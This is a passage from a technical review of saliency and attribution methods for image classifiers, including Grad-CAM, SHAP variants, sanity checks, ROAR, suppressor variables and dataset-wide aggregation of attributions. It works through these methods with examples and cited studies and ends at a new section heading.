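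They also proved that this happens even without training. In a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and no access to the lower half of its grid, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but the experiment suggests training doesn't remove the problem.

HiResCAM made the opposite mistake by leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank, although the model was cut off from only the bottom 24%. The five usable rows of the grid correspond to roughly the top 80 rows of pixels, but they draw on the top 170 because the convolutions overlap. Evidence from the middle of the image therefore appeared near the top. Multiplying position by position corrects the weights, but it can't correct this displacement, which comes from the grid.

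### How SHAP splits credit among pixels

SHAP can assign a value to every pixel, so it doesn't need a coarse grid. But neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, and SHAP then divides the credit among them. It does this because Shapley values are symmetric, which means that two features that add the same amount to every subset of the others must receive equal values (Cai, 2025, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*).

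Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of 100 pixels in a patch of fur is visible, and 0 otherwise. In any order of revealing the pixels, the first of the 100 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other 99 add nothing. Each pixel comes first in 1/100 of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/100.

Now suppose that a single pixel in the background adds 0.05 to the output. The patch matters 20 times as much as this pixel, but on the heatmap the background pixel is five times as bright as any pixel in the fur. The values are all correct, and those in the patch still sum to 1, but a reader looks for bright pixels and doesn't add up the faint ones.

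### Sampling error

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the number of subsets of those pixels has 15,105 digits. Software therefore has to estimate SHAP values, for example by averaging over a random sample of pixel orderings.

In the fur example, each random order gives the whole credit of 1 to a single pixel. After 100 orders, about 37 of the 100 pixels would have an estimate of zero, another 37 would have the correct value of 0.01, and the remaining 26 would have at least twice that. The patch would look speckled instead of uniform. Those 100 orders would take about five million runs of the network, because the network runs again for each pixel revealed. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value would take almost 10,000 orders.

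Splitting credit among pixels shrinks each SHAP value, which makes sampling error worse. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), when measurements are noisy, the number of samples needed grows with the noise variance divided by the square of the SHAP value. Dividing one region's credit equally among 100 pixels therefore multiplies the samples needed for each pixel by 10,000.

Sampling works well with few features. In an experiment in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), 200 samples gave a relative error of about 0.005 for ten features, but the number of samples needed rose sharply as features were added. The gradient-based shortcut for images needs far fewer runs, but it reintroduces gradient noise.

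### The background decides which side of an edge gets the credit

A pixel that already equals its background value always gets a SHAP value of zero, because revealing it doesn't change the image. So if the background is black, every black pixel gets zero.

Suppose a network detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels by computing $f = x_2 - x_1$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The left pixel is black and the right one is white, so $f = 1$.

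| Background | SHAP value of the black pixel | SHAP value of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

All three rows use the same network and image. For a photograph of a penguin, the white belly would tend to get the credit with a black background, and the dark back with a white one.

Sarpong and Commey point out that many implementations default to zero, which for images usually means black. The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, which is less extreme but still unlike any normal photograph. Averaging over many real images as backgrounds avoids relying on a single colour, but each background adds computation.

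There may be no test that identifies the right background. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physics equations, advises researchers to report the background with every map, because different backgrounds answer different questions and the maps need not be correlated. In its comparison of two backgrounds on two problems, the faithfulness score did not differ meaningfully between backgrounds.

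### Regions that help only when the rest is hidden

SHAP averages a region's contribution over versions of the image that range from almost empty to almost complete, and weights each amount of visible context equally. About half of the average therefore comes from versions in which less than half of the regions are visible. A region that raises the class score in those versions can get a high SHAP value even if it lowers the score in the real photograph.

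In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) deliberately produced this effect. They added a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures, then trained a ResNet-50 to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. The marker raised the cat score when little of a cat was visible, presumably because it at least ruled out a bird, but lowered the score when the evidence for a cat was already strong.

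They found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In a photograph of a flagpole, they revealed enough of the surroundings for the network to give "flagpole" a score of 9.87. Adding the flag reduced that to 7.05, yet SHAP gave the flag a value of +3.76. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire reduced the score from 9.00 to 7.80, but SHAP gave the fire +3.60.

Their alternative, the least core, also comes from game theory. It divides the score so that every group of regions gets at least as much credit as it would score alone. If that is impossible, it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. If the rest of the photograph scores higher without the flag, the rest must receive almost all the credit, leaving little for the flag. This reduced the flag's value to 1.77 and the fire's to 0.85. The exact calculation has a condition for every subset of regions, so it's no easier than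 exact SHAP, and they too relied on sampling.

It isn't clear how common such regions are. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed 354 for ResNet-50, but selected them because the contribution changed sign. SHAP's value is not exactly wrong, since the flag does help when the network has little other evidence. But a user who asks why the network recognised this photograph will probably misread a large positive value on a region that lowered the score.

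### Grouping pixels into regions

Most practical versions of SHAP for images reveal a whole region at a time. The regions can be square patches or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. With 64 patches, 100 random orders take 6,400 runs of the network instead of five million. Pixels in the same region also no longer split the credit, so if the 100 pixels of fur form one region, that region gets a value of 1.

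Every pixel in a region gets the same colour on the map, so if a region contains an ear and some of the lawn behind it, the lawn is highlighted too. SHAP's standard image software starts with the whole picture and repeatedly halves the rectangle with the highest value until it reaches a set number of model runs. It divides the credit evenly among the pixels of any rectangle it hasn't split. Each split takes two runs, so a limit of 100 runs allows about 50 splits, and many rectangles still straddle the edge of an object.

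*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rectangles with regions that follow the image. It first merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, then splits those regions along the same boundaries. Twenty participants each ranked four kinds of map for four images by how well the maps helped to explain the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of rankings, Grad-CAM in 33% and the rectangles in 6%.

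However, the image's colours determine those boundaries before the network runs, so a crisp outline around a dog is not evidence that the network separates the dog from the lawn.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that the choice of unit is a central decision because it determines what an explanation can express. They use shapes, which they find by taking connected areas lighter or darker than some brightness threshold and filling any holes. The shapes can be nested, and each gets a SHAP value and a label such as "large elongated structure".

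Like Muzellec and colleagues, they tested the maps by adding and removing the top-ranked pixels. These are the average probabilities of the predicted class on ImageNet, over three networks (higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion):

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.685 | 0.253 |
| SHAP with about 50 superpixels | 0.736 | 0.223 |
| ShapBPT | 0.792 | 0.175 |
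| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 |

The unit of attribution thus makes a large difference even when the Shapley rule stays the same. On photographs of galaxies, however, ShapBPT had a better deletion score than MorphoSHAP, 0.074 against 0.116.

In one study, 43 participants chose MorphoSHAP's map as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. But when they had to guess the object from only the highlighted parts, they did slightly better with Grad-CAM (91.7% against 89.7%), so people don't necessarily prefer the map that best helps them recognize the object.

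Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a network relies on fine texture. Their formula also never hides pixels that belong to no shape, so those pixels can't receive any attribution, even if the network uses them.

### Measuring how spread out a map is

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a single number for how widely an explanation spreads its attributions. First convert each attribution $\phi_i$ into its share of the total, ignoring signs, and then take the entropy of the shares:

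$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Take a map with four regions. If one region has 97% of the attribution and the others have 1% each, the entropy is

$$-(0.97\ln 0.97 + 3 \times 0.01\ln 0.01) \approx 0.17.$$

If each of four regions has 25% of the total importance, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest possible value. In the earlier example, the entropy is 0.69 for Grad-CAM's map (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for HiResCAM's map (4, 0, 0, 0).

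The maximum entropy grows with the number of units, from 3.9 for a 7 by 7 grid to 10.8 for 50,176 pixels, so raw entropies of a Grad-CAM grid and a pixel map aren't comparable. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of networks that read documents, therefore normalises the entropy. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.12 for the concentrated map above and 1 for the even one.

Low entropy doesn't make a map correct. A method that always marked only the top-left pixel would have an entropy of 0 for every image. The correct map for the 100 pixels of fur has an entropy of 4.6, which falls to 0 if we group those pixels into one region, even though the network hasn't changed. Entropy also ignores position, so 100 scattered pixels score the same as a solid patch of 100 pixels. It measures how evenly importance is divided among pixels, which is only part of what people mean by clutter.

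### Keeping only what the prediction needs

Another way to get a cleaner map is to look for a small part of the evidence that is enough to preserve the prediction. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the channels of the last convolutional layer, or to the patches of a vision transformer. Grad-CAM instead adds up all the channels, including many that aren't needed for the prediction.

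DD-CAM borrows a procedure that programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. It switches off a group of channels and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. If so, it leaves those channels off; otherwise, it tries other or smaller groups. Suppose there are eight channels and the prediction needs only channels 2 and 4. The procedure first discards channels 5 to 8, then channel 1, then channel 3. It stops when switching off any remaining channel would change the prediction, and draws a map from those that remain.

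On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, DD-CAM improved modestly on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. For the three convolutional designs that average their activation maps, showing the network only the highlighted parts lowered its confidence by 13.9% with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM. For vision transformers, where Grad-CAM works badly, confidence dropped by 8.3% with DD-CAM and 78.5% with Grad-CAM. On the same three convolutional designs, DD-CAM took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.024 seconds for Grad-CAM.

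The difference was larger on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked the disease. Overlap with the marked area (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.263 for DD-CAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. The network may not have relied on the marked areas, so the higher overlap doesn't show that DD-CAM was more faithful. Grad-CAM's whole-map weights probably don't explain its low score, because the network was a DenseNet, a design in which those weights normally cause no problems. DD-CAM also stretches a small grid over the image, and Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it imprecise.

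A minimal explanation can leave out evidence that the network used. If any one of 100 interchangeable channels is enough to preserve the prediction, DD-CAM keeps one and discards the other 99, and which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. SHAP would give all 100 the same small value. DD-CAM's map is easier to read, but a blank area on it means only that the network could make the same prediction without that area.

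*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) instead searches for a minimal set of pixels. For each image, it trains a small network to produce a mask that keeps the prediction and the internal activations similar, with penalties for large or ragged masks. For one photograph of a dog, the mask kept only about 5% of the pixels, and the classifier's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.26 to 0.53, apparently because the rest of the picture had been lowering it.

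The size of these masks depends heavily on the penalties. In five examples that Suhail and colleagues compare with Grad-CAM, the weight of the penalty on mask area ranges from 5.3 to 80, and without that penalty the mask can grow to cover the whole object. In another example, a small mask included both a dog and its leash. Suhail and colleagues interpret the leash as a shortcut the classifier learned from its training images. If they are right, the mask was correct to include it.

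## Is the clutter a fault of the method or a true picture of the model?

Like the highlighted leash, clutter in general might be a mistake by the saliency method, or it might correctly show what the classifier relies on. Researchers disagree about which. Experiments can settle part of the disagreement, but not the part that comes from people using "important" in different senses.

### The case for each answer

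Critics of the methods argue that many maps depend more on the image than on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some marks are certainly wrong, as when Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that the network could not use. The checkerboard of specks that max-pooling produces can't reflect anything the network has learned, because it looks much the same in an untrained network.

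The opposing view is that a network has no reason to use only the parts of a picture a person would choose. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered photographs. The network reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on complete photographs, so scattered pixels evidently contain plenty of information about the label. If a network collects a little evidence from everywhere, a correct map will be cluttered, because a clean one would leave out much of the evidence the network uses.

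That experiment shows that scattered evidence is available, but not that ordinary networks use it. When Hooker and colleagues gave the altered photographs to a network trained on complete ones, its accuracy was only 0.5%. (The grey pixels were unfamiliar to that network, so this doesn't show that it ignores scattered evidence either.)

### A feature that is useless by itself

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of background pixels that reveal the lighting in a photograph. They don't show what the object is, but a network can use them to correct for how the object is lit.

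Suppose the label $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $n$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The model receives two inputs and subtracts one from the other:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The model is always right. Someone who knew only $x_2$ could do no better than chance. But without $x_2$, the best rule uses the sign of $x_1$ and is right about 84% of the time.

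For a linear model with independent stand-ins for absent features, each SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive. Both averages are zero here, so

$$\phi_1 = s + n, \qquad \phi_2 = -n.$$

If $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the SHAP values are 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. The mean absolute SHAP value is $E|s+n| \approx 1.17$ for $x_1$ and $E|n| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for $x_2$. The suppressor therefore appears about two thirds as important as the feature that contains the label. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the two features are equally important by gradient magnitude.

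Whether this is an error depends on the meaning of importance:

| Meaning of importance | What is true of $x_2$ | Is it an error to mark $x_2$? |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the feature | Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1 | No |
| Accuracy depends on the feature | Without it, the best accuracy falls from 100% to about 84% | No |
| The feature is associated with the label by itself | It gives no information about $s$ | Yes |

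An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor measuring $x_2$ fails needs the explanation to mark $x_2$, but the same mark would mislead a biologist searching for signs of a disease.

The literature on suppressors mostly uses the biologist's standard. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several other methods failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for a similar problem with two inputs and showed that most of the methods it studied give the suppressor some importance. These results are sound, but they show a fault in the methods only if importance means association with the label.

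Choosing different stand-in values doesn't remove the problem. Sarpong and Commey call SHAP interventional if the stand-ins are independent of the known features and conditional if they fit them. They summarise a dispute over which version to use. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management. They object that independent stand-ins test the model on inputs that never occur, which can give correlated features implausibly large attributions.

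In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, so the two versions disagree. The expected output is $\tanh(x_1)$ if only $x_1$ is known and 0 if only $x_2$ is known. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{s + \tanh(x_1)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{s - \tanh(x_1)}{2}.$$

The mean sizes of the conditional SHAP attributions are about 0.78 for $x_1$ and 0.22 for the suppressor, $x_2$. Conditional SHAP reduces the suppressor's share of the total from 41% to 22%, but $x_2$ still gets some credit because it helps the prediction once $x_1$ is known.

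Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature is a proxy for one it does use. Kumar and colleagues note that this helps an auditor looking for proxies for a protected characteristic, while others consider it a paradox. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed a weakness in interventional SHAP by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

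### Scrambling the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

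Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the signed attributions before and after randomization dropped to zero almost immediately.

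According to Adebayo and colleagues, the outline is visible because integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the pixel values. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is. A map can therefore show a neat digit even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right, because random clutter also passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a standard measure of similarity between maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that drew random specks would get an excellent score. The noise in plain gradients probably raises their score too. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and checked how the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation clearly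 outperformed plain gradients.

A correct map may also fail the test, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a correct map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections preserved so much of the signal that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were significantly correlated.

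The choice of task also affects whether a method passes. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so trained and random networks might both reasonably highlight it. They made composite pictures from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the first group determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed on this task after failing on the original ones.

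### Watermarks with and without meaning

In the more recent *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied what networks learned instead of scrambling their weights. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared.

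The networks learned to use the clue. Those trained with the uneven watermarks had a 92% chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, but only a 79% chance when watermarks were equally common on both.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and an approximation of SHAP. In all three conditions, pixels in a watermarked area received about twice the average attribution. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%.

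They then reversed the brightness encoding, giving bright pixels low values and dark pixels high ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the SHAP approximation and one other method now gave the watermark *less* attribution than the same area without it. If the background was zero, as is common, reversing the encoding would have switched it from black to white, which may explain the change in attribution. Either way, a reader of the original maps could easily have mistaken an effect of the encoding for a shortcut that the network had learned.

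This is good evidence that the method is often at fault, but it doesn't show that every highlighted watermark was an error. Watermarks received the most attribution in networks trained without them, and they did impair those networks' predictions, lowering the ranking score from 90% on clean pictures to 87% when half had watermarks. The study also didn't test plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

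Hooker and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked pixels contain the information needed to classify a picture. Their procedure, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has these steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

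A good ranking should make the accuracy fall sharply. Retraining is necessary because a network can fail on altered images just because they look unfamiliar, as the 0.5% result shows.

The researchers repeated this for 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks each time. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation did less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad was also no better than random. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the image, did far better. So did VarGrad, which takes their variance instead.

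The result suggests that the brightest pixels in a gradient map are often not the most informative ones. However, the score also depends on the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used a trained network to choose them. These are the accuracies after retraining:

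| Share of pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large gap. ROAR therefore penalises scattered maps even if they mark the right pixels. When Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAR counts this as an improvement, although blurring can't add information about the network. ROAD, a variant designed to fix other problems with the test, had the same bias, with accuracy falling in 78 of 81 comparisons. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may be partly due to this bias, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

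A map can even get a perfect score without depending on the model. In an example from Song and colleagues, an image has two random pixels, and the label equals the first. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score, because a network retrained without that pixel can only guess. But the map would be the same for a model that used only the second pixel.

ROAR also explains the data better than it explains the original network, because the retrained network can use whatever evidence remains, such as an exact copy of a deleted feature.

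### A block that contains no information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) addressed part of this problem in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by building a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the information was in each image. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

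The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the researchers kept the digit at the top in every image, the maps highlighted only the digit.

They call this feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. A simple model shows how it arises. Suppose an image has ten positions, all zero except for a +1 or −1 at one of the first five, and that value is the label. The model

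$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right. Its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the others, wherever the label happens to be. This is the correct derivative, because putting a value at any of those positions would change the output. But it doesn't show which position decided this image. (With a background of zeros, SHAP gives all the credit to the right position.) Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same uniform gradient, and they found it in trained networks with 10,000 hidden units.

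The researchers also used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. The gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit. The saliency method was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks. Work on Distractor Erasure Tuning, a training method, also attributes clutter to the model's lack of robustness. Still, although the original maps correctly showed how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, the square pattern wasn't evidence for the prediction, and a user who read it as evidence would have been wrong.

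As in the background experiments by Kim and colleagues, the unchanged predictions show that the network didn't need the square, but the square may still have affected the score. BlockMNIST is also a very simple task, but Shah and colleagues found related problems in photographs. They retrained networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy when less than about 40% of the image remained, while for adversarially trained networks the highest-ranked pixels did. ROAR's bias toward certain shapes might explain some of this difference.

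### Counting false positives

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark that counts any attribution to pixels unrelated to the label as an error. Its 64 by 64 pixel images show T-shaped or L-shaped figures on a background of independent noise, smoothed noise or a real photograph. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. Harder tasks move and rotate the shapes, or make the label depend on whether the two shapes have the same sign.

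Researchers trained three kinds of model on 40,000 images per task and tested 16 attribution methods. One score measures the share of attribution that falls on the pixels that define the class, and another measures how far the attribution would have to move to match those pixels.

No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and a plain edge detector beat nearly all of them on two of the harder tasks with smoothed noise. One of those two tasks used shapes that stood out strongly from the background, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. This may have favoured the edge detector. Models with similar accuracy could also have very different maps.

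The main objection is that some of these false positives may correctly describe the model. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, so a background pixel next to a shape becomes a suppressor. Suppose $x_1$ in the earlier example is a pixel on the shape and $x_2$ is the background pixel beside it. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is perfect and the SHAP values are exact, but only 59% of the total attribution falls on the shape, and the other 41% counts as an error under XAI-TRIS.

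Clark and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that users often expect highlighted features to be truly related to the label. They also reject faithfulness as a standard because it too can assign high importance to suppressors. Their defence is reasonable for users who want to learn about the data, but it doesn't help those who want to know what the model does.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method designed for the stricter standard. PatternLocal approximates the model near one input with a linear function, then converts that function's weights into a pattern of how the inputs vary with the output. After extensive tuning, it consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS.

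In the suppressor example, such a conversion replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the output, divided by the output's variance. This turns the weights $(1, -1)$ into

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\right) = (1, 0).$$

All the importance now goes to the input that contains the label, and none to the suppressor $x_2$. But a user who saw only this result would not expect the output to fall by 1 when $x_2$ rises by 1.

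## What is lost when attributions are averaged over a dataset?

Users usually measure dataset-wide importance by computing attributions for many examples and averaging them. Averaging is simplest for a table, where a column such as age means the same thing in every row.

Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the attribution of feature $j$ in row $i$ of a table with $n$ rows. Users can average these numbers with their signs or without them:

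$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_{ij}, \qquad \text{mean absolute value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\phi_{ij}|.$$

Applying the second formula to SHAP values gives mean absolute SHAP, which the standard SHAP software uses to rank features. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten examples of scientists using them, including a wastewater treatment study that selected the top 4 of 32 features and an ageing study that selected the top 20 of 48.

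### Why signed means cancel

Suppose a model predicts electricity demand, and outdoor temperature raises the prediction by 3 units on half of the days and lowers it by 3 on the other half. Although the mean absolute value is 3, the signed mean is 0, so temperature wrongly appears not to matter.

Signed SHAP values can average to zero even for a feature whose effect always points the same way. If a linear model predicts 0.1 times a patient's age and the patients are 40, 50 and 60 years old, the SHAP values are 0.1 times each patient's distance from the average age, or −1, 0 and 1. These add up to zero, and would do so with any other weight. If the features are independent and the dataset itself is the background, the signed mean is zero for every feature of every model.

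A fixed background avoids this, but then the signed mean depends on the background. With a background age of 0, the three SHAP values are 4, 5 and 6, and their mean is 5. With a background age of 50, the mean is 0 again.

### Noise that more data does not remove

Absolute values prevent cancellation, but they also prevent random errors from cancelling. Suppose each computed attribution is the true value $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, for instance because the software sampled too few feature orders. The mean absolute value then approaches

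$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)} + \mu\big(1 - 2\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| True attribution in every row | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 |

A feature that contributes nothing gets a score of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.90 of a feature that contributes 0.5 every time. Adding rows only makes these two numbers more precise. (The suppressor variable in the earlier example also scored 0.80, but there the model really used the feature. The score can't distinguish the two cases.)

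If the noise is equally strong for all features, averaging over enough rows still ranks them correctly. But noise often differs between features. A feature that contributes nothing but has noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 scores 0.96 and ranks above the one that contributes 0.5.

The problem is much worse when users add up scores over many features. Suppose images are aligned so that each pixel can be treated as a fixed feature, and 10,000 pixels are irrelevant while 100 are relevant, each with a true attribution of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, the irrelevant pixels have a total score of about 8,000 and the relevant ones about 90, so the relevant pixels get about 1% of the total when they should get all of it.

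More computation per attribution helps only slowly, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Taking 100 times as many samples reduces $\sigma$ to 0.1. The irrelevant pixels then total about 800 and the relevant ones 50, so the relevant pixels still contribute only 6% of the sum.

A remedy that takes less computation is to estimate each attribution twice with independent samples, multiply the two estimates, and average the products. The errors then cancel, leaving the mean squared attribution, which is 0 for the irrelevant pixels and 0.25 for the relevant ones. This works only for sampling error, because if the gradient itself fluctuates between similar images, both estimates contain the same fluctuation.

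### Different summaries, different rankings

Even without noise, averaging hides whether a feature matters a little in every row or a lot in a few. An attribution of 0.5 in every row has the same mean absolute value as an attribution of 10 in 5% of rows and 0 in the rest.

Okeson and colleagues summarised the same SHAP values in four ways and found that the feature rankings differed. The summaries were the mean absolute value, the range from lowest to highest, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the share of people for whom a feature was among the top three. In a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73 compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But hours worked was among the top three features for 34% of people, compared with only 20% for capital gain.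 Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had extreme values.

They then showed seven of the ten developers the usual ranking, followed by all four rankings. Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings to look for odd behaviour or bugs. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a data error. The developers also became less confident in their first answers, and one said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Several worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings. The study was small, and because everyone saw the usual ranking first, some of these discoveries may have come from taking a second look.

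The full range of a feature's attributions is even more sensitive to noise than their mean absolute value, because the range grows as rows are added. For pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the range is about 6.5 with 1,000 rows and 7.7 with 10,000.

Most words are absent from most documents, so combining attributions over text also requires choosing how to treat documents that lack a word. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, scores a word's global importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute attributions. This gives the same ranking as the mean absolute value in a table with no missing entries, but in text it favours common words. If "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in 1,000 documents and "puck" has 0.5 in 10 documents, "the" scores 3.2 and "puck" scores 2.2.

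In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) compared this score with two alternatives, together called GALE. One averages a word's absolute attributions over only the documents that contain it, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "puck". The other lowers LIME's score for words whose attributions are spread over many classes.

They tested each ranking by deleting the highest-ranked words from every document and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Deleting the words ranked highest by LIME's own score worked only slightly better than deleting words at random. For classifying sentences as positive or negative, averaging over occurrences worked best. For sorting newsgroup posts into 20 classes, the score that accounted for classes worked best, probably because a plain average dilutes the importance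 of a word such as "puck", which matters for hockey posts but not for the other 19 classes. The best way to combine attributions therefore depends on the task, even when the attributions come from the same method.

### A score of zero for a feature the model needs

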